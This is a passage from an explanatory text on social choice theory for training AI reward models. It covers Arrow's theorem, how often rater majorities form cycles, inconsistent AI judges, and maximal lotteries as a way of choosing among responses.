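The theorem applies to reward models because their scores always form a ranking. If the training method accepts any set of rankings, respects unanimity and has no dictator, then its ranking of two responses must sometimes depend on where raters rank a third. A developer can choose how this happens.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that one has to weaken the independence condition, which still leaves many usable rules. For example, Borda satisfies a milder condition given in the textbook chapter *Aggregation*. Under this condition, the winner can't switch from one response to another if every rater keeps the two in the same order, with the same number of responses between them.

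Independence is also probably not always desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the political theorist Gerry Mackie about the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln should clearly not affect the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. But Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and was not irrelevant in any ordinary sense.

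The theorem does not apply if raters' preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose raters disagree only about length, and each likes a response less the further its length is from their ideal. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, such preferences never produce a majority cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. Real raters also care about tone, accuracy and other qualities, so a developer can't count on their preferences having this structure.

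Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to ask raters for grades such as "good" or "poor" instead of rankings. Ordering responses by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades, but it requires raters to mean much the same thing by "good". The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that output probabilities instead of a ranking.

### Two conditions with the same name

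Economists and psychologists also use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on choice probabilities that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied in 1959. It says that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies it. If we extend the model to choices from a larger set $Y$, the probability of choosing $y$ is

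$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in Y} e^{r(z)}}$$

and the odds of $y$ against $y'$ are always $e^{r(y) - r(y')}$.

The colour example from the previous section shows that a method can satisfy Luce's condition but violate Arrow's. The fitted model predicts odds of 58 to 42 for red against blue, and adding yellow to the available colours does not change them. But without green in the training data, the same five people's judgments would give odds of 40 to 60. Luce's condition constrains a model's predictions once it has its scores, while Arrow's constrains how people's judgments determine the collective ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Arrow's condition when they criticise reward-model training.

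Luce's condition also has a problem with near-copies. If someone adds a second, almost identical blue, the formula cuts red's share from 58% to about 40%, although in reality the two blues would mostly take votes from each other.

### Mishra's policy conclusions

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from theorems of this kind that developers should be required to disclose their voting rules, for example in a new model's model card. Mishra also concludes that developers should build models for particular groups of users, because no model can be aligned with everyone.

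The case for disclosure is sound even without Arrow's theorem, because different rules can pick different responses from the same judgments. In an example from the paper, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. This produces a majority cycle like the one in the care-home example. Output 2 wins a plurality vote, but output 1 wins an instant runoff. (Mishra appears to have swapped these winners.) Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny would all pick output 2, because its only defeat, 55 to 45 against output 1, is the narrowest in the cycle.

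Mishra also suggests that all developers could agree on one rule. That would make their models easier to compare, but an auditor would need to know more than the rule's name. As the colour example showed, the result under Borda can depend on which responses the model writes and how often raters see them, so a useful disclosure would have to include both.

The conclusion about narrow models relies on a different theorem, which Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can respect unanimity and also give at least two people the final say over some private matter each, such as the colour of their own walls, for every set of preferences. Mishra infers that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension".

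That goes too far, because Sen's theorem shows that a conflict arises for some preferences, not for every user. The theorem also concerns a single outcome for everybody, while a chatbot can give different people different answers. *Aggregation* traces the conflict to "nosy" preferences, which concern what other people get. Separate models can serve private tastes, such as a wish for short answers, but so can one model that adapts to its user. Neither approach would satisfy someone who wants nobody to receive instructions for building a bomb.

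### Majorities and strength of preference

The main argument for comparing majorities is that if a developer passes over a Condorcet winner, more than half of the raters would have preferred it to whichever response the developer chose. Foley and Maskin add that majority comparison can favour compromise. In their example, 45% of voters rank Red, Purple, Blue, 25% rank Purple, Red, Blue, and 30% rank Blue, Purple, Red. Purple has the fewest first places but beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. Borda also picks Purple, so the example is a stronger argument against counting only first places than against Borda.

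The main argument against Condorcet-consistent rules is that they don't account for strength of preference. If 51 raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke in it and 49 find the joke deeply offensive, the answer with the joke wins. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method use the size of a majority, but that measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Foley and Maskin concede that Borda partly accounts for intensity and that majority comparison does not.

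Arrow replied that "it seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that numerical utilities don't avoid the impossibility unless they can be compared between people, but that many good rules become available if they can. Such a comparison seems possible in the joke example, where most people would say that the 49 have more at stake. But Borda would still choose the majority's response, as it always does when there are only two. With more responses, its measure of intensity depends on which others the model happened to write, as in the colour example. A developer who wants to give weight to strong feelings would do better to ask raters about them directly.

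## How often do raters' majorities form cycles?

In theory, majority cycles are almost unavoidable once there are enough responses, but in elections they are rare. Part of the conflict comes from mixing up three questions: whether majorities form a cycle anywhere among the responses, whether there is no Condorcet winner, and whether a single rater's own choices form a cycle.

The care-home example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the model writes a fourth response, D, and all 100 raters like it best. A, B and C still form a cycle, but D beats all three and is the Condorcet winner. None of the raters has circular preferences.

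If no two responses tie and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. We can find it by starting from any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. Without a winner, there is always another response to move to, and because the list is finite, we must eventually return to one already visited.

### When scores can follow every majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the Annals of Statistics, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when there is no cycle. If there is a cycle, no such scores exist, because each response in it would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. That response can be given the highest score and removed, and repeating this step with the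 remaining responses scores them all.

To match every majority, the scores only have to get the order right, not the size of each majority. Ordinary training can still miss such scores. The colour example from earlier has no cycle, so scores with blue first, red second and green third would match every majority, but Bradley-Terry training puts red first.

Looking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle contains one. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ in a longer cycle, then either $y_3$ beats $y_1$, which closes a cycle of three, or $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and dropping $y_2$ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

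A cycle of three also needs at least one fairly close vote. A rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three win rates add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most two thirds. In the care-home example, they are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, which add up to 2. A developer who finds every majority above two thirds can therefore rule out cycles altogether.

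### Cycles in random rankings

The simplest model of disagreement is *impartial culture*, in which each rater is equally likely to pick any of the possible rankings. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three raters can produce 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of these, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. With very many raters, the figure rises to 8.8%. Liu and colleagues instead treat every possible division of the population among the six rankings as equally likely, and find a cycle in about 6% of cases.

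A cycle is more likely when there are more responses. For example, 300 responses can be divided into 100 groups of three. When three raters rank at random, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove in general that, with at least three raters, the chance of no cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows.

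The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. For $n$ responses and $m$ raters it is roughly

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three raters, −2/3 for five and −1 for any even number.

We can derive the exponent for three raters with a rough argument. A rival defeats a response if at least two of the three raters rank the rival higher. If the response is in the top fraction $x$ of every ranking, a random rival defeats it with probability about $3x^2$. To be undefeated against $n$ rivals, the response therefore needs an $x$ of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less. The chance that a given response ranks that high with all three raters is about $n^{-3/2}$. Since there are $n$ responses, the chance that one of them is undefeated is about $n \cdot n^{-3/2} = n^{-1/2}$.

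For three raters and random rankings, one can work out the chance of a winner exactly. The figures for cycles are lower bounds after the first row:

| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 84% | at least 16% |
| 10 | 68% | at least 32% |
| 100 | 26% | at least 85% |
| 1,000 | 9% | almost 100% |

Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for random rankings and an odd number of raters. Liu and colleagues extend it to the *Luce model*, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight, which is the same for all raters and lies between two fixed positive limits. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Liu and colleagues care about the missing winner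 because Nash learning, a training method in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response, settles on a single response only if there is a Condorcet winner.

### Few raters or few responses

Under the Luce model, a rater prefers a response with weight $\lambda$ to one with weight $\lambda'$ with probability $\lambda/(\lambda + \lambda')$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the weights differ, a majority of the whole population prefers the response with the larger weight, so the population has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem appear only in the panel, which is a few raters drawn from a population that a reward model could represent perfectly.

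The probability of a cycle therefore depends on whether the number of raters or the number of responses grows. With three responses weighted 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this probability goes to zero as more raters join. If the panel stays at three and the model keeps writing responses, a cycle becomes practically certain. Adding raters doesn't eliminate cycles when the weights are equal, because the population is then evenly split on every pair and chance decides each majority.

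Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, argue that elections have many voters and few candidates, while RLHF has a fixed panel of raters and a massive pool of possible outputs. The pool is that large if it includes everything a model could write, but raters typically rank only a few outputs, as Liu and colleagues point out. A cycle among outputs that nobody has compared cannot affect the fitted scores.

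A limiting result can also require a very large number of responses before it takes effect. Liu and colleagues prove that the Condorcet winner eventually disappears as the number of responses grows, even if almost half the raters have arbitrary rankings, as long as the rest follow the Luce model. Suppose 49 of 101 raters all put the same response first, and the other 52 rank at random. The favourite then beats any given rival if at least two of the 52 prefer it. Among 1,000 responses, the chance that it loses to even one is less than one in a billion. That chance would reach 50% only with more than 40 trillion responses.

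The proved upper bound for the Luce model is similarly loose. Even with three raters and equal weights, it stays at or above 100% until there are around $10^{30}$ responses. The paper's simulations show that the rate already holds at 100 to 400 responses. However, the strongest favourite in them had a weight of 1.65, against 1 for every other response, so a rater would prefer it to any other given response only 62% of the time.

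Real responses also differ from random rankings in ways that make cycles less likely. Every rater would rank gibberish below a sensible answer, but the fixed limits on the weights rule out such agreement. Near-copies of an answer also tend to rank close together, so fifty versions of one answer don't create fifty independent chances of a cycle. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites an argument that impartial culture significantly underestimates how often there is a Condorcet winner. It also reports simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their distance from each candidate, as in many models of politics. These had a Condorcet winner in 98% of cases with three candidates and 59% with fifty.

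Some kinds of structure in voters' preferences rule out cycles. Preferences are *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates, support switches from one to the other at most once along the line. With an odd number of voters, such preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. *Map of Elections* (2024) generated 480 artificial elections from many models of voter preferences, some more orderly than others, and 55% had a Condorcet winner. How often cycles appear in simulations therefore depends mostly on the model of disagreement that the researcher chooses.

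### Everything in the Smith set

If there is often no Condorcet winner, developers could accept any response from the Smith set. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest this for language models. They think one text is unlikely to beat every other possible text, but expect the Smith set to contain a core of high-quality responses.

Berchenko and Liu prove that, for random rankings by a fixed odd number of raters, the chance that the Smith set contains every response approaches 100% as the number of responses, $n$, grows. Intermediate sizes are very unlikely. With three raters, the chance of a single winner falls like $n^{-1/2}$, while the chance of a Smith set of exactly three falls like $n^{-3/2}$. When the Smith set contains every response, a guarantee that a method picks from it rules out no responses.

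Real raters would probably share a strong enough dislike of bad answers to keep them out of the Smith set. But the set could still include many competent answers to a question like the one about the care home, where reasonable people disagree and margins are small.

### Cycles in elections

Election data give a very different impression from random rankings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked several collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner:

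| Collection | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |

Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, the narrowest of the three margins was 46 votes. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method picked the same winner in 14 of the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, and the other two involved ties, so the choice among those rules hardly matters for elections like these.

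Cycles also appear to be rare among voters. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. An older summary of 37 studies, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes, concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

These elections had thousands of voters and usually five to seven candidates, many of them from parties whose positions voters know. The online polls look more like AI training. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 voters, and InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses. More than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner.

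Many of those cases may be ties, which are common in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a varied collection that includes sports results as well as votes. There was a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases. In another 8%, some candidate lost to nobody but tied with at least one rival. In the remaining 6%, every candidate lost to another, which implies a cycle. Among rankings of cities, that last share was 35%. Cycles are evidently not rare in some kinds of data, so the figure for national elections may be a poor guide to ratings of chatbots.

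### Cycles in ratings of AI responses

There is very little direct evidence about raters. Finding a cycle requires several people's judgments of at least three responses to the same prompt. Nobody seems to have published a cycle rate for MultiPref, for PRISM (in which people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies) or for newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* analyzed MultiPref and HelpSteer2 one pair of responses at a time, which cannot reveal a cycle. Liu and colleagues say that cyclic preferences occur in real data, but the study they cite is about a large electorate.

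The most promising source for a cycle rate may be Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset. A model's usual responses to a prompt are much alike, so the dataset uses responses deliberately sampled to differ from each other. Its cycle rate might therefore not hold for ordinary training data.

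Small panels produce some cycles by chance, so a researcher would have to show that cycles are more common than chance would produce in a population whose majority preferences contain no cycle. If all six rankings of three responses are equally common in the population, and three randomly chosen people rank all three, their majorities form a cycle 5.6% of the time. If different people judge each pair, a cycle appears 25% of the time, because each majority is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, and two of the eight possible results are cycles.

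Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline for cleaning preference data that looks for circular labels among similar prompts and responses. Where these labels contradict a reward model checked against human-verified labels, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. This makes sense if the cycle comes from careless labelling, but if it comes from a real disagreement, as in the care-home example, the cleaning settles the dispute before the voting rule is applied.

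*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn cyclic preferences, but it doesn't measure how often raters produce them. It reports that Bradley-Terry reward models do no better than guessing on cyclic preferences, while the researchers' own model is almost perfect. The researchers built the test sets to contain cycles, with 216 to 363 items each, from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4. Their model gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow on a plane, and response A beats response B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart then form a cycle.

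Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge for language models. The candidates were language models and the "voters" were measures of performance. In formal logic, for instance, the ranking of three models from best to worst was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity of output. These rankings produce a cycle because GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three measures.

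Raters could form the same pattern if each of three qualities mattered most to a third of them. But the researchers searched many sets of three measures for cycles, which makes finding one much more likely. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested for structure, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Single-peaked preferences never form a cycle when the number of voters is odd. The raters in the previous section who disagreed only about length had preferences of this kind.

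### Judges who contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a consistent ranking. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is a cycle with only one person voting. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised a way to measure this, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models. If a judge compares every pair of $n$ items, and item $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons, the number of circular triples is

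$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts those in which one item beats the other two, which are exactly the triples without a cycle. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair produces cycles in a quarter of the triples on average. The same formula works for a group if $s_i$ is the number of other responses that response $i$ beats by majority vote.

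A judge without circular triples may still be unreliable. Someone who ranked the items at random each day, and answered every comparison from that day's ranking, would produce no circular triples, but their order would change from day to day. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well repeated runs agreed when language models ranked homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest circular triples, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable.

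Several studies find that AI judges often make circular choices. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures how often a judge's preferences among three models' outputs contradict each other. According to Pokharel and colleagues' review of this work, the problem is worse for weaker judges and for items of similar quality.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in every pair, many times, on four tasks. A mixture of several consistent rankings could often explain the answers, while no single ranking with random errors could. This resembles the way raters with different consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle. For example, when choosing whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman,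 but strongly picked the old woman over the athlete.

The mixture need not reflect different values, because explaining some models' answers about the half-lives of atoms also took several rankings, even though half-lives have a correct order. People's answers to the dilemmas about the runaway car, taken from an existing crowdsourced dataset, fitted a mixture of about 2.6 rankings. Such a mixture could produce majority cycles, but people with different rankings often still have a Condorcet winner.

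If developers use an AI judge's labels in place of human ones, the judge's circular choices affect training. The developers would then find cycles in their data even if the preferences of the people they wanted to please contained none.

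## What is a maximal lottery, and what does it guarantee?

When majority preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so a majority can object to whichever one a developer picks. A maximal lottery instead gives each response a probability, set so that no single response and no other lottery beats it on average.

To compare two lotteries $p$ and $q$, draw one response from each and ask a random rater which is better. The chance that the rater prefers the response from $p$, minus the chance that the rater prefers the one from $q$, is the *expected majority margin*:

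$$M(p,q) = \sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if $M(p,q) \ge 0$ for every lottery $q$. Checking single responses is enough, because the margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the responses in it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners", where "weak" means ties are allowed.

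### A game between two players

Suppose two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses $y$ and the second $z$, the first player scores $M(y,z)$ and the second scores $-M(y,z)$. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, like rock-paper-scissors, and a maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for it. A player who uses one can't lose on average, whatever the other does.

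Such a strategy always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It says that in a finite zero-sum game, a player who has to reveal their probabilities first can secure as much as one who reveals them second:

$$\max_p \min_q M(p,q) \;=\; \min_q \max_p M(p,q)$$

Exchanging the two players flips the sign of every payoff, which turns the left side into the negative of the right side. Their common value $v$ therefore satisfies $v = -v$, so it must be zero. This means some lottery guarantees a payoff of at least zero against every rival, which makes it a maximal lottery by definition.

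To find one, a developer can solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge v \ \text{ for every } z, \qquad \sum_y p(y) = 1, \qquad p(y) \ge 0$$

Each response $z$ that a rival might give adds one constraint, and the best $v$ is always zero. Computers solve such programs quickly even for thousands of responses. The solution is nearly always unique, and is certain to be if the number of raters is odd and each has a strict ranking.

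### The care-home example

In the care-home example, A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. All three responses need some probability, and each must exactly tie with the mix. For A, B and C in turn, this means

$$0.20\,p(C) = 0.30\,p(B), \qquad 0.30\,p(A) = 0.50\,p(C), \qquad 0.50\,p(B) = 0.20\,p(A)$$

The solution gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the *other two*. The three margins happen to add up to 1, so A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

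To check this, suppose a rival always picks B. Half the time it faces A and loses by 0.30, which lowers its average margin by 0.15. It faces C 30% of the time and wins by 0.50, which raises the average by 0.15. The rest of the time it faces B and ties, so its average margin is zero. The same calculation gives zero for a rival that always picks A or always picks C. A needs the largest share because B beats C by so much, and only A beats B.

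Other ways of choosing all lose to some response:

| Choice | A | B | C | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | none |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | B, by 0.067 |
| A random rater's favourite | 40% | 35% | 25% | A, by 0.055 |
| Always A (ranked pairs, Schulze) | 100% | 0% | 0% | C, by 0.20 |
| Always B (Borda) | 0% | 100% | 0% | A, by 0.30 |

### Repeated discoveries

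In 1965, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a version of the rule that uses only the direction of each majority, not its size. Peter Fishburn studied the idea in much more detail in 1984. Political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists later reinvented it without knowing of the earlier work. In machine learning, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues introduced the same lottery in 2015 as the *von Neumann winner*. They were studying dueling bandits, a problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to learn which are best.

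Unlike the version defined above, Kreweras's ignores margins, so it gives all three responses in any three-way cycle equal chances, however lopsided the contests are. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, show that ignoring margins can also leave everyone worse off. In their example, five raters rank nine responses, and the majorities are so symmetrical that each response gets a one-in-nine chance. All five raters would prefer a lottery that moved the probability of three of these responses to three others. They prove that the version with margins never leaves everyone worse off in this way, and that no other way of weighing majorities in the game avoids the problem in every case.

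### When the lottery mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, a maximal lottery mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and any such mix includes at least three responses. If the lottery gives one response all the probability, no other response beats it, so it is the Condorcet winner. A mix of only two responses can't be maximal, because one of them beats the other. Always choosing the stronger one would beat the mix, since it ties when the mix chooses the same response and wins when the mix chooses the weaker one.

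They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the lottery mixes responses because majorities form a cycle, and a large minority alone does not cause mixing. If 51 raters prefer one response and 49 prefer the other, the first gets 100% of the probability. In the earlier variant of the care-home example where B is the Condorcet winner, B would also get 100%, although 65 raters put something else first.

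How often a lottery randomises therefore depends on how common cycles are, and in most elections with recorded rankings it would pick one candidate with certainty. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated elections under a model in which every possible division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely. The lotteries often did not randomise, especially when there were few candidates. With up to 21 candidates, they gave fewer than four a chance of winning on average, under assumptions that Brandl and colleagues consider reasonable. The version that uses margins also spread its probability much less evenly than Kreweras's version, so its outcomes were easier to predict.

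Picking a random rater's favourite, by contrast, gives some probability to every response that any rater puts first. But nobody seems to have run such simulations for a language model, which can produce far more than 21 responses.

### Poor responses and copies

A maximal lottery gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set. If it did, it would lose to a rival lottery that dropped those responses and kept the others in the same proportions. The two would be even on average when the original drew a member of the Smith set, and the rival would win by a majority when the original drew an outsider. But no lottery beats a maximal lottery. A Condorcet winner therefore gets all the probability. By a similar argument, a response gets none if there is another response that every rater prefers to it.

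Adding exact clones of an answer does not change the probability of any other answer. If the model writes a second copy of C, the two copies share C's 30%, while A and B keep their 50% and 20%. Adding the same copy changed Kemeny's choice from A to B. If most raters prefer one copy of C to the other, the preferred copy gets the whole 30%. In the earlier example, where the model wrote answer P in three wordings and a slightly less popular answer Q once, minimax picked Q, but the maximal lottery gives each wording of P a third and Q nothing. Real paraphrases only roughly meet the definition of clones, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

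### Taking part

As an earlier section explained, no Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner can guarantee that raters never do better by abstaining. Maximal lotteries can, if a rater prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ when they are more likely to prefer a draw from $p$ to a draw from $q$ than the reverse.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $N$ be the margins without some new raters, counted in votes, and let $G$ be the margins among the new raters alone. Let $q$ be the maximal lottery without them and $p$ the one with them. By definition,

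$$N(q,p) \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N(p,q) + G(p,q) \ge 0$$

$N(p,q)$ is at most zero because it equals $-N(q,p)$, so $G(p,q)$ must be at least zero. As a group, the new raters therefore like the result with their votes at least as much as the result without them.

The assumption about how raters judge lotteries is strong. Suppose ten more people with the ranking A, B, C join the original hundred. The lottery changes from 50% A, 20% B and 30% C to about 55%, 9% and 36%. The newcomers get both their favourite, A, and their least favourite, C, more often, and B less often. If we draw one result from each lottery, they are exactly as likely to prefer the new lottery's result as the old one's. But a newcomer who finds B almost as good as A, and C useless, would have been better off not joining.

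### Merging two groups

Maximal lotteries also satisfy *reinforcement*. If a lottery is maximal for two separate groups of raters, it is also maximal for their pooled votes. This follows from the definition, because the sum of two nonnegative margins is nonnegative.

A stronger version, which says that the pooled group must choose *only* what both groups chose, can fail. If a second hundred raters have the exact reverse of the rankings in the care-home example, their lottery is also 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, because a lottery that balances the original margins also balances the reversed ones. When the two groups merge, all the margins cancel and every lottery becomes maximal. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, this can happen only when the merged group has more than one maximal lottery, which is very rare.

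Brandt's *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* compares six voting methods on eleven well-known paradoxes. Schulze's method suffers from four, including the no-show paradox and failures of reinforcement, and Borda suffers from three, including failure to choose a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries avoid all eleven, though this result needs a qualification about what happens when a response gains support.

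### Why this lottery and no other

Many lotteries are Condorcet-consistent. For instance, one could give large majorities more weight by cubing every margin before solving the game. In the care-home example, the lottery would then pick A with probability 78%, B with 5% and C with 17%. A developer needs a reason to prefer the original to such variants.

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (*Econometrica*, 2016) that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both reinforcement and a strict condition on clones called *composition consistency*. Under this condition, clones must not affect the probabilities of other responses, and they must divide their combined probability as the rule would if they were the only options.

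Each condition excludes rules that the other allows. Cubing the margins handles clones correctly but violates reinforcement. Picking a random rater's favourite satisfies reinforcement but violates composition consistency, because it divides C's share between two copies using only the preferences of raters who put C first, rather than those of all raters. No deterministic rule satisfies both conditions, so a developer who wants both has to use a lottery.

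The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the rule responds continuously to changes in the votes and almost always produces a single lottery. The 2016 proof treats a group of voters as a set of proportions, and the 2026 note by Brandl and Brandt extends it to ordinary finite groups. The note also shows that the theorem requires infinitely many possible alternatives. If the number is finite but at least four, other rules can meet both conditions, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal. There are only finitely many texts below a fixed length, so for language models the uniqueness result holds only approximately.

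### A partial escape from Arrow's theorem

A second theorem starts from Arrow's conditions. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), the group compares lotteries as well as single options, and it prefers $p$ to $q$ when $M(p,q)$ is positive. This comparison respects unanimity, treats all raters alike, and makes the choice between lotteries over A and C depend only on how raters compare A and C. Brandl and Brandt prove that no other comparison meets all three conditions if there are at least five options. The maximal lotteries are those to which the group prefers no other lottery.

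The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility only by restricting raters' preferences over lotteries. Raters may rank the responses in any order, but, as in the participation result, they must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better response. For example, a rater who ranks A first, B second and C third must be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, because the coin toss is equally likely to give something better or worse than B. But a rater who thinks that B is nearly as good as A, and that C abandons a family in need, would choose B.

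If raters weigh each response by how much they value it, as economists usually assume, the impossibility result applies again. The one exception is when each person only sorts the options into good and bad, because approval voting then satisfies the conditions. To defend the restriction, Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, which found significant evidence that people do judge lotteries by how often one beats the other. That may be true for small gambles, but it seems doubtful for people asked about medical or legal advice.

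The theorem also gives up Arrow's requirement of a consistent collective ranking. Even one person's preferences over lotteries can form a cycle under this restriction. Suppose someone ranks four options a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries:

- $p$ always gives c.
- $q$ gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- $r$ gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

Here $p$ beats $q$ whenever $q$ gives d, which is 60% of the time. $q$ beats $r$ by 40% to 36%, with ties when both give d. But $r$ beats $p$ whenever $r$ gives b, which is also 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt reply that a group can choose without a complete ranking as long as it has an option that nothing else beats, which a maximal lottery always provides.

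Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for language models partly because of this theorem, which they describe as meeting "the key desiderata" of Arrow's theorem in a setting with probabilities. That description is too broad without the restriction on preferences, and readers could take it to mean that a third response never affects the odds between two others. In the care-home example, removing B leaves C with a 60–40 majority over A, so C's probability rises from 30% to 100% and A's falls from 50% to zero. Removing a response is sure to leave the other probabilities unchanged only if the lottery gave it no probability, as with green in the colour example.

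### An urn process that approaches the lottery

A group can approach a maximal lottery without anyone collecting rankings or calculating margins. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a procedure that uses an urn of balls, each labelled with one option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and says which option is better, and that option becomes the decision for the round. The voter then relabels the losing ball with the winner's label and puts both balls back. Occasionally, someone instead draws a single ball and gives it a random label.

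If $p(y)$ is the share of balls labelled $y$, then apart from the random relabelling, the expected change in that share is proportional to

$$p(y)\sum_z p(z)\,M(y,z)$$

The sum is the average margin of $y$ against the current contents of the urn. Options that beat the current mix become more common, and options that lose to it become rarer. In the care-home example, an urn with equal numbers of A, B and C balls would at first gain A and B and lose C. At 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, all three sums are zero and the urn is balanced.

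Brandl and Brandt prove that, with enough balls and a low enough rate of random relabelling, the urn stays close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time, and so does the long-run record of decisions. Some random relabelling is needed because, without it, all labels but one eventually disappear.

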